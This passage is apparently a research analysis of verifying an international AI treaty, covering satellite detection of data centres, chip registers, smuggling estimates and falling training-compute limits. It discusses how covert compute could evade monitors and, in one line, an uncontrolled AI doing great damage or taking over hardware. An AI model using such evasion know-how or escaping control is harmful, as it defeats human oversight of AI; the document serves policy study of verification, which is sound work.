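The remaining 55% doesn't measure how much a treaty body would miss, because Epoch AI is compiling a database and doesn't need to find everything. It prioritises the largest sites, mostly covers the United States, and generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. The 45% also doesn't show that monitors could find nearly half of all hidden chips, because hardly any of the companies on Epoch AI's list were trying to hide, and some had published their sites' power capacity themselves.

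The sites are also far larger than the ones in question here. Epoch AI lists 96 data centres with a combined capacity of 15.1 GW for computing equipment, an average of nearly 160 MW each. When discussing what it misses, Epoch AI calls data centres below 100 MW "smaller" and warns that they could add up to a significant amount of compute. Its database therefore offers little evidence about sites near 10 MW and almost none about a site with 100 chips.

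Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 in Memphis and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, offer a check on the rule that one H100-equivalent draws about a kilowatt. They imply about 1,200 and 800 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A 10 MW site with similar hardware would hold between 8,000 and 12,000, close to Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000. That number will rise as chips do more computing per watt. Satellites detect the cooling, so a detection target expressed in chips would need updating with each generation of hardware, even if the satellites stayed the same.

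One of Epoch AI's discoveries shows how much a search depends on knowing where to look. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked at images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including AWS and Microsoft data centres near one of Meta's, but in that case they were already examining a business park known for data centres. Neither example tests whether they could find a site by searching a whole country without a tip.

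Some large AI data centres also lack the conspicuous outdoor cooling that is supposed to reveal them. Standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one of them can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Amazon didn't choose this design to evade a treaty, and Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips get hotter.

Once analysts have found a site, they can often estimate its size well. Epoch AI uses the number of cooling units and fans to estimate the electrical power drawn by a site's computing equipment, and thinks 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The main risk is misidentifying the equipment. When its researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. An error like that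 could make a legal site look like a violation, although a visit would soon correct it.

Large sites also give monitors more time. The sites tracked in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt, and satellites can photograph the building work throughout. Analysts could therefore discover a very large cluster before its owner switched it on, in time to stop a training run that might take only hours.

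Open research works less well for countries and companies that publish little. Epoch AI's *Coverage* estimates that an older database of chip clusters included 43% of Meta's computing power in early 2025 but none of Apple's. The database included about 2% of the chips that NVIDIA designed for sale in China, and Epoch AI calls its coverage of Chinese companies particularly poor. The United States would probably worry most about hidden sites in China, where its researchers have the least public information.

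### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

Baker explains that monitors can check that few advanced chips are at undeclared sites by trying to catch chips on their way there or to detect them after they arrive. The evidence on buildings makes catching them on the way look more promising. A small data centre resembles many other buildings, but AI chips come from a few factories, and a record of where each chip went would lead inspectors to it whatever the building looked like.

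AI chip production is concentrated in a few companies, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. In the worst case, governments could stop production.

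Detection by such a system would depend less on the size of the violation than detection by satellite does. A register has an entry for each chip, so inspectors could notice 16 missing chips, not just 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if no new chips could escape monitoring, monitors would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. They would then have to account for a fixed stock that slowly wore out, and every hidden chip they found would permanently reduce it.

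That first search is a serious weakness because companies have already bought millions of chips with no treaty register to record them. The number of these chips that nobody can trace to an owner roughly limits how large a hidden cluster could be, and tracking new chips does not lower that limit.

New chips could also escape monitoring. Scher and Thiergart call protocols for checking a chip's location relatively straightforward, but warn that a violator could tamper with them and that current chips probably aren't secure enough. Koopmanschap and Barten add that stealing chips in transit gets easier when a violator needs fewer of them. If the compute needed for a violation fell far enough, a secret factory for simpler chips might also become feasible, although it would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

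Koopmanschap and Barten may also overstate how well chip tracking compares with searching for buildings. They examine in detail how building searches fail at each size, but they treat a complete chip-tracking system as technically sufficient and assume that governments implement it successfully. They don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's registers. If officials falsified the records, tracking could fail as badly as a satellite search. Chip tracking still has an advantage for small violations, but nobody has tested that advantage even on the scale of Clymer's four missed sites.

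Scher and Thiergart list both chip tracking and satellites as measures, and negotiators could use them together. If a register showed that 3,000 chips had gone missing, analysts would know roughly how large a site to look for, and perhaps which customer to ask first. Customs records, which Wasil and colleagues recommend for tracking key components, could narrow the search further.

### Combining methods

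*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes satellite images as especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Analysts pick out a suspicious building, and inspectors go inside to find out what it is. News reports, social media posts and documents from data centre suppliers can point to more suspect sites. Design checks on declared data centres would make sure they contain no undeclared clusters, which satellites could not see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also recommends satellite images as one method among several, but its data come largely from Epoch AI, so they are not independent evidence of what satellites can find.

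One argument for combining methods is that it raises the chance of finding a site. If three methods each had a 40% chance of revealing a site and failed independently, at least one would succeed 78% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten make this argument for satellites and electricity records. A building that looks ordinary from above may have an unusual electricity bill, or the reverse.

The failures are related, however, because a smaller site has less cooling equipment, uses less electricity, employs fewer people who might talk and leaves fewer sales records. If each of the three methods had only a 5% chance of finding a site, the combination would still miss it about 86% of the time, even if the failures were independent. Combining methods can therefore make detection much more reliable at a size where each already works fairly well, but it won't help much with sites that each method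 would almost always miss. These probabilities are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Some methods are useful only for confirming a suspicion. Sensors for vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions might reveal an underground facility that cameras cannot see, but they have to be close to it, so someone would already need to suspect the site. Intercepting communications is also of limited use, because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster.

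Detection by informants depends less on the size of the building, since a single employee can reveal a small site as well as a large one. A small site has fewer employees, but it still needs people to buy, install and maintain the chips.

#### Concealment and secret intelligence

All these estimates become less reliable if the owner actively hides the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say the range of what is possible then "carries large uncertainty", and their conclusion that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might stay hidden is an untested judgement. They also consider a site of 100,000 difficult to conceal. The AI Futures Project, which models secret AI programmes for a scenario called *AI 2040*, reports in *Additional research for Plan A* that team members had different intuitions about such programmes and that substantial uncertainty remains.

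Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than open researchers can. They have better satellites, intercepted communications and informants, and they can combine these in ways they don't publish. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the true detection limit depends on these capabilities and that little about them is public. A state considering a secret data centre would not know the limit either, which might deter it. But other parties to a treaty couldn't check an agency's claim that it would find a site of 500 chips, so smaller states without such agencies would have to trust it.

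### The distance from 16 chips

Open research suggests that satellites can find facilities as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 625 times the MIRI draft's limit of 16. If concealment raises the detectable size to 100,000, the ratio is 6,250. The drafters chose their limit for reasons other than detectability and concede that inspectors probably can't monitor it reliably. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 16 kilowatts, less than a fifth of the smallest size that Koopmanschap and Barten examined, and even clusters of that size had no distinctive exterior.

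Many of the hidden sites that matter to MIRI fall within this gap. A site with 1,000 H100s could break the draft's training limit in about a month, and satellites would probably miss it. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 chips, the hardware would cost around $30 million, which many companies and almost any government could afford. To catch such a site in time, the parties would have to rely mostly on chip records and informants.

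Satellite monitoring could be much less sensitive if the limit were 10^27 FLOP. A site of 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach that limit, so even if monitors missed every smaller site, they would have years to discover a prohibited run at any one of them. They would have less time if the owner combined several sites or hid a larger one. A concealed cluster just under 100,000 H100s, which Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out, would reach 10^27 FLOP in about ten months.

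## What share of AI chips could go unaccounted for?

Smugglers had probably brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power. That estimate is the best public evidence of how many chips can be diverted from the legal supply chain. Whether such a loss would be acceptable depends on what an agreement prohibits. The AI Futures Project thinks that a government hiding 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. But the same chips could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in under three hours.

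### Counting the stock

Epoch AI publishes an estimate of who owns the world's AI chips. In April 2026 it described one million H100-equivalents as about 5% of the total, which puts the total at about 20 million. The main American cloud providers hold around 16 million of these, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post that uses Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's figures imply that about half of the remaining four million are in China, but that share is uncertain, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the size of China's total an unanswered question.

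Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has matched only about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity to particular data centres, although governments could order the big cloud companies to disclose the other addresses. Even with an address, inspectors wouldn't necessarily know who was using the chips. According to the same post on cloud rental, Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents from cloud providers.

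The total is also uncertain. The April statement accompanied a correction. Epoch AI had not properly subtracted Oracle's NVIDIA chips from the category "Other", which inflated both that category and the world total by about one million H100-equivalents. The error was larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all smuggling into China. A treaty body with access to factory records should be more accurate, and it would need to be, because it couldn't detect a 1% shortfall using accounts that could be off by 5%.

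### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China despite the restrictions (90% interval), or about 1.5% to 8% of a stock of 20 million. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit instead of 16-bit speed, but this makes little difference for NVIDIA's chips.

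The researchers estimated the total from both the export and import sides of the trade. On the export side, they added up the quantities alleged in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90% of this. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, although they explicitly claim in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, while NVIDIA itself counted the equivalent of 86,000 at the company's sites. Treaty inspectors would look for the same kind of gap between deliveries and stock. Most of the allegations remain unproven, so Epoch AI discounted them before scaling them up to account for undetected smuggling.

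Scaling up from detected diversion to total diversion is the weakest step. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Across that range, the same evidence gives totals that differ by up to a factor of eight. The central estimate from this method is 530,000.

At the Chinese end, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers journalists had found by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then allowed for buyers who avoid middlemen. This gave about 700,000. The two results agree fairly well, but they rely on some of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. Outside estimates are not fully independent either. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers moved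 140,000 chips in 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. The ChinaTalk figure builds on the CNAS one, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

Investigators who work from trade records find far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 chips for $1.7 million. At the same average price per chip, the 50 shipments would contain about 440 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate.

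A treaty body might still find chips that had been smuggled. Selling these chips is legal inside China, and some dealers advertise online, so a Chinese government that wanted to comply could make the owners declare them. If it wanted to cheat, it could hide chips that it had imported legally or made at home. Smuggling figures therefore show how many chips traders can get past one country's export controls, and a government could hide more or fewer than that from a treaty body.

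Chips can also become unaccounted for at the factory. *The H20 Problem*, from the American think tank IFP, reports that TSMC made over three million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in breach of US rules. If factory records name the wrong customer, inspectors who rely on them will start by looking for the chips in the wrong place.

### Where the 98.5% comes from

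*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes an agreement the group would like to see. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side could audit. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a little of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres so large that they would be very hard to hide. Inspectors would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC.

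Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the share of AI compute in large, declarable data centres at about 99%. Unlike that figure, which only describes where chips are, the 98.5% also has to allow for a government trying to divert some before the agreement starts.

The project's supplement on covert programmes estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins a competent diversion effort one year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan competently. Alexander's hidden 1.5% is just above the top of this range.

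The covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* is smaller. In a discussion of the scenario, a co-author explained that its branch about Chinese cheating assumes about 500,000 covert H100-equivalents, out of 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. That is 0.25%, well inside the range but far below 1.5%, which would be 3 million. The median estimate from the group's own model in July 2026 was three times as large, at about 1.5 million, or 0.75%, before allowing for detection.

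A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026), apparently another of the plan's authors, writes that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. This fits the 500,000 figure if a leading company had about 15 million H100-equivalents, which is plausible given a world total of 200 million.

It is optimistic to assume that diversion begins only a year before the deal, because smuggling is already under way. Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.33% of the 2029 stock, more than the covert project in the scenario. By then many of the chips may have worn out, and others will be in data centres that their owners have no reason to hide. Better records may also help. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the US government introduced rules in January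 2026, as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China, that require chipmakers to verify their customers and their customers' customers. CNAS (2025) suggests going further by requiring owners abroad to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. Neither measure would locate chips that disappeared in 2024.

All these percentages leave out ordinary phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model on these devices would take 5–10% of the world's supply, which no government could assemble in secret. Leaving them out seems safe even under a stricter limit. If the frontier model took 10^26 FLOP, a run of 10^24 FLOP would still need roughly 0.05–0.1% of the supply, or millions of devices, and slow connections would make the real number higher.

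### Why a small share might not matter

The AI Futures Project argues that losing track of a small share of chips is tolerable because a cheater would fall too far behind. In its scenario, the agreement takes effect in 2030, about a year before superintelligence would have arrived without it. A reader asked why a covert project would then need more than ten years to do one year's work. The author replied that progress depends heavily on compute, and that about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents were going to AI research. A covert project with 500,000 would have 1/200 of the compute that had been going to research.

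If research speed were proportional to compute, a year's work would take the cheater 200 years. The project expects it to take much less, and one likely reason is that covert researchers could read what everyone else discovers, since Plan A would make companies publish their AI research. To limit how much this helps a cheater, the two governments would slow the discovery of better algorithms and let AI improve mainly through larger training runs, because a covert team can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre.

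One reason to doubt the decade is that the hidden chips could supply the raw compute for a very advanced AI system well before it was over. A reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that the fictional company in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, used 4 × 10^28 FLOP to develop Agent-5, its most advanced system. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100-equivalents would perform that much computation in about six and a half years, and the project's median of 1.5 million would take little more than two. These times are not forecasts, because developing such a system would also require human and AI researchers and many failed experiments.

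Another reader, however, thought that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use. If so, a project lasting more than a decade would have to replace its entire stock at least once, from a supply chain that both governments were watching. This would make the project harder to sustain, but it wouldn't hinder a run that takes a few weeks.

The AI Futures Project concludes that a covert programme would have too little chance of success to make cheating worthwhile. A reader of the group's blog replied that China might sign the agreement mainly to slow the United States down and keep a covert programme as a bonus, a motive the reader said the group had overlooked. In that case, even a project with poor prospects could be worthwhile.

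### Share or number?

MIRI argues that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. It disagrees with the AI Futures Project largely because the two propose different agreements. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, companies in monitored data centres keep building better AI, so a cheater has to overtake them with far fewer chips. Under the MIRI draft, training above 10^24 FLOP stops everywhere, so a cheater only has to exceed that limit while monitored developers are not advancing.

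Suppose a government hides 500,000 H100-equivalents and the monitored stock grows from 200 million to 400 million. Under Plan A, the cheater's share halves and its position gets worse. The growth makes no difference under the MIRI draft, because the hidden chips can still carry out the same training runs.

In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader proposed that governments destroy many existing chips, the chip factories and the machines used in them, so that the AI race would not restart immediately if the agreement collapsed. One of Plan A's authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but warned that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would gain little advantage under Plan A, might matter a great deal during a shutdown. By 2040, such a project might have improved its algorithms by a factor of ten or a hundred and be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone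 else was still negotiating.

The reader wasn't convinced, arguing that governments willing to blow up their own chip factories would probably be too afraid of AI to cheat, and that a rival that discovered a covert project would likely bomb it. A covert AI would also find less to exploit in a world without large data centres and robots, whereas in Plan A a cheater with a smarter system could try to take over part of an enormous stock of both. Another participant objected that even frightened governments would be tempted to cheat, because each would gain power from an AI slightly better than its rival's. The author thought the answer wasn't obvious.

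The reader's argument makes a shutdown look less fragile, but it relies on governments being sincere, and a detection target is meant for cases where one isn't. MIRI's measure is safer for an agreement that halts AI development.

Plan A also can't rely on shares all the time. From the mid-2030s, the two governments would hold AI at about the level of the best human experts while researchers worked on making more powerful systems safe. During that pause, a covert project would have a fixed target to overtake, much as it would under the MIRI draft. The monitored side would still have vastly more compute and millions of expert-level AIs to defend itself with. That would help more against a rival government seeking military superiority than against an AI that its own makers can't control, because such an AI could do great damage even if its makers had only a tiny share of the world's chips.

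### How many chips could an agreement afford to lose?

For an agreement with a fixed training limit, the tolerable loss follows from the limit and from how long monitors need to find a hidden cluster:

tolerable number of chips = training limit ÷ (compute per chip per year × years until detection)

At 40% utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year. If monitors need a year to detect hidden chips, they can tolerate about 80 H100-equivalents under a limit of 10^24 FLOP and 80,000 under a limit of 10^27. The table compares these numbers with Alexander's 1.5% and with Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling.

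| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.0004% | 1 year | 1,000 years |
| 80,000 | 0.4% | 9 hours | 1 year |
| 300,000 (Alexander's 1.5%) | 1.5% | 2.3 hours | 14 weeks |
| 660,000 (smuggling estimate) | 3.3% | 1.1 hours | 6 weeks |

The times of a few hours are theoretical, since a developer could hardly use 300,000 chips efficiently for such a small run. But it could use 1% of them and finish in ten days, or use all of them to do a hundred such runs at once. The shares are also a worst case because they assume that one violator controls all the missing chips. Hundreds of unconnected buyers with a few chips each are a much smaller threat.

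To meet a limit of 10^24 FLOP by accounting for chips alone, inspectors would have to locate 99.9996% of the stock. Epoch AI's correction for Oracle was more than 12,000 times the number of chips they could miss. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would require them to locate 99.6%, which is more than Plan A's 98.5% but which a good register could perhaps achieve. Slower detection makes both tasks harder. If monitors needed five years to find a hidden cluster, inspectors could miss only 16 chips under the lower limit and 16,000 under the higher one.

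Percentages also become misleading as the stock of chips grows. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, 80,000 would be only 0.04% of them, and inspectors who located 98.5% would be missing 3 million, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in ten days. Negotiators who want to enforce a fixed training limit should therefore state the tolerable loss as a number of chips, because a fixed percentage would allow more hidden chips as the legal stock grew.

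Epoch AI lists twelve cases of alleged chip smuggling, ten of which involve enough computing power to pass 10^24 FLOP within a year. Only the two largest, Supermicro and Megaspeed, could pass 10^27 in that time. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. If these were H100s, investigators could ignore any one of those orders under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but a buyer of 300 could break a limit of 10^24 in about 14 weeks.

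## How fast would the targets have to fall as training gets cheaper?

The number of hidden chips that an agreement can tolerate shrinks every year, because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and newer estimates are as high as 60. If a dangerous training run needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today, it would need 16 after about six years at the slower rate, or about a year and a half at the faster one.

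Algorithmic efficiency improves when researchers find model designs, training methods or data that let developers reach a given level of capability with less training compute. A fixed training limit therefore permits more capable models each year. If efficiency triples every year, a developer using 10^24 FLOP two years into an agreement could train a model that would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. After a little over four years, 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP at the start, which is the top of Aguirre's range for the leading models of early 2025. To keep prohibiting the same capabilities, governments would have to divide the limit by three every year.

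### Why the estimates differ

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted scaling laws to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The evaluations used Wikitext and Penn Treebank, two collections of text on which researchers test how well a model predicts the next word. The scaling laws separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly factors between 5.3 and 1.8.

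Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability with benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics or coding. Models soon outgrow any single benchmark, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ keeps the score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Once models from different years are on one scale, researchers can compare how much compute each needed to reach the same level. The resulting estimate is about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean no progress at all, so the result fits almost any view of how fast training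 is getting cheaper.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate: the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. This comes from fitting a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached a given capability with the least training compute.

The estimates differ partly because they include different things. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only the main training run, while MIRI's also counts improvements in post-training. "Catch-up" means reaching a capability that another model already has, which is easier than reaching it first because latecomers can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models.

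Benchmark scores may also exaggerate the gain. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader found a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given score plausible, or slightly high, but thought it overstated real catch-up progress because test questions leak into training data and developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained to reason at length. The author replied that such training might simply be progress, like the earlier switch to a better model design, but conceded that the comparison could be unfair if newer models save training compute by using more when they run.

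All three estimates rely on models that developers happened to build, not on controlled experiments. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* explains that the estimate comes out too low if the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, and too high if developers with little compute make up for it with better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It also notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

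*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three figures that agree much better: the eight-month halving time, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. Their agreement is weak evidence because the methods have little in common. The halving time comes from text prediction, Amodei's figure is an informed guess, and Gundlach and colleagues took the fall in the price of using open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices.

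The right rate for a treaty depends on what it is meant to prevent. If a dangerous model already exists when the agreement starts, a violator only has to catch up with it, and the higher estimates are more relevant. MIRI wants to prevent a superintelligence that nobody has built. A violator could not copy one or train on its outputs, so the lower estimates are probably a better guide.

### From 10,000 chips to 16

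Suppose a dangerous run needs 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest facility that satellites are thought to find reliably. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year and the length of the run stays the same, then after t years

chips needed = 10,000 ÷ r^t

The number reaches 16, the MIRI draft's cluster limit, when t = log(625) ÷ log(r).

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after one year | Years until 1,000 chips | Years until 100 chips | Years until 16 chips |
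|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3,300 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 6× | 1,700 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 16× | 625 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 60× | 170 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Even at the slowest rate, satellites would probably miss the site after one year, unless analysts learned to find buildings a third as large. MIRI expects an agreement to take a year or two to come into force. At 60× a year, the number of chips could fall from 10,000 to 16 before then.

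By the same arithmetic, the thousandfold gap between Aguirre's limit and MIRI's equals a little over six years of progress at a threefold yearly gain, or less than four at sixfold. If governments adopted Aguirre's limit and lowered it to keep pace with that progress, they would soon have to find clusters as tiny as those MIRI's limit covers from the start.

The table assumes that small runs benefit from better methods as much as large ones do, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares newer methods with the LSTM, a type of network commonly used for language before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. At the performance a transformer reaches with 10^15 FLOP, the tested improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about eight. With 10^16 FLOP, the factor could be 20. A halving every eight months from 2012 to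 2023 would add up to a factor of about 90,000. These experiments were at least a million times smaller than the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so they can't show how much a run on 16 H100s would gain. But they give some reason to think that the last steps down the table would take longer than the formula predicts.

#### Faster chips

Better chips make a violation harder to see because it needs fewer physical chips, less electricity and a smaller building. It still takes the same number of FLOP and the same number of H100-equivalents, since that unit measures speed. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat hardware progress, which makes any given limit harder to enforce, separately from algorithmic progress, which forces governments to lower the limit.

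Suppose chips double their computing speed per watt every two years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, a run that needs 10 megawatts today would need only 16 kilowatts after 4.5 years, compared with 5.9 years on today's chips. If algorithms improve 60-fold a year, better chips would shorten the time by only about six weeks. Hardware progress therefore matters most if algorithms improve slowly, or if an agreement slows them down.

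### Reviews, emergency powers and schedules

The main international drafts expect their limits to go out of date, and they give different people the power to change them.

| Response | Source | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the threshold | Miotti's 2023 treaty | The parties, meeting in Geneva | At least once a year |
| Ordinary change to a limit | MIRI draft, Articles III(4)(d) and IV(1)(a) | The technical body, subject to veto by any Executive Council member | Any time |
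| Emergency change | MIRI draft, Article III(4)(d)(i) | The technical body's Director-General | At once, for 30 days |
| Review conference | MIRI draft, Article XIV(5) | The Executive Council convenes it and invites all parties | Every three years |
| Restrictions on research | MIRI draft, Article VIII(1) | The technical body's Research Controls division defines the boundaries | Continuously |

Scholefield and colleagues describe the yearly meeting in Geneva and report that Heim and Koessler would revise thresholds as often as "every couple of months". The best interval depends on how fast training gets cheaper. Just before a yearly review, the limit would be too high by a factor of three at the slowest rate and 60 at the fastest. With a review every two months, the error would never exceed a factor of two. But Heim and Koessler were writing about regulation, where an official can change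 the threshold. Rival states would find it hard to negotiate a new limit six times a year.

The MIRI draft avoids this by letting its technical body act between conferences. Under Article XIII, the body can test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the thresholds should change. It could put the results on a common scale like the one Ho and colleagues built from benchmarks, which they say can also reveal sudden accelerations in progress. These tests would miss any improvement that a secret project kept to itself, because they would cover only models from legal developers.

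The voting rules favour whichever limit is already in force. The United States and China can each veto a change by the technical body, and even an emergency cut lapses without the Council's approval. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement. But leaving a limit unchanged also weakens the agreement, because the same limit permits more capable models every year as training becomes more efficient. A state that wanted looser rules could therefore get them by vetoing each cut, without proposing anything.

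A fixed schedule would instead lower the limit on set dates unless the parties agreed to stop it. The MIRI draft has no such schedule, and the open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for falling thresholds but gives no rate or dates. A schedule would need a rate, and estimates range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. If the drafters chose 3 and the true rate was 16, the limit would be too high by a factor of more than five after one year and 28 after two. In the opposite case, the limit would be too low by the same factors and would prohibit harmless models.

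#### What a falling limit would run into

A schedule that divided the limit by three each year would soon take it below what monitors can observe. The limit would fall from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 in a little over four years, and someone with an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could break that lower limit in about a week. The limit would also equal the draft's monitoring threshold by then, so unless the parties had lowered that threshold too, inspectors would have no legal training runs to watch and learn from.

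This objection applies less to lowering the legal limit than to lowering the detection target. A lower limit can be useful even if inspectors would probably miss the newly banned runs, because law-abiding companies would still comply and informants would have something to report. But it does not help inspectors find the chips. Even at declared sites, where inspections depend less on the limit, Koopmanschap and Barten expect costs to rise as more people become able to break the rules.

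Falling limits would also affect ordinary users. If the cluster limit fell threefold each year along with the training limit, it would drop from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. Soon after, it would cover powerful gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and consider it morally undesirable to try. A limit that started at 1,000 H100s, like Aguirre's threshold for remote permission, would take more than six years to fall to a single chip at the same rate.

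Algorithmic progress also sometimes comes in jumps, which a steady schedule would not match. Scher and colleagues cite the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. After a similar discovery today, a training run that needs 10,000 chips would need only about 1,400, and the next scheduled reduction might be months away. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training data. If that pattern continues, a smooth schedule would be too strict in most years and far too lax after a breakthrough.

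The emergency power in the MIRI draft is better suited to a sudden jump in efficiency, if the technical body learns of it. A published discovery would be easy to notice, but the experiments in that paper suggest that some improvements help mainly in large runs, so researchers might not recognise a breakthrough from small tests. By the time its value was clear, several groups might already know the method.

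### Slowing the fall instead

MIRI's main answer is to stop researchers from making training cheaper. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue that capability depends on both compute and algorithms, so if governments limit only compute, better algorithms will keep improving AI.

Article VIII(1) of the draft restricts four kinds of research. Paragraph (a) covers training methods for general-purpose AI that would greatly increase capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed. Paragraph (b) covers distributed training outside monitored facilities and methods designed to evade the thresholds. Paragraphs (c) and (d) cover advances in making AI chips and the design of faster or more efficient ones, partly because efficient chips use less electricity and are easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such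 as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities towards superintelligence.

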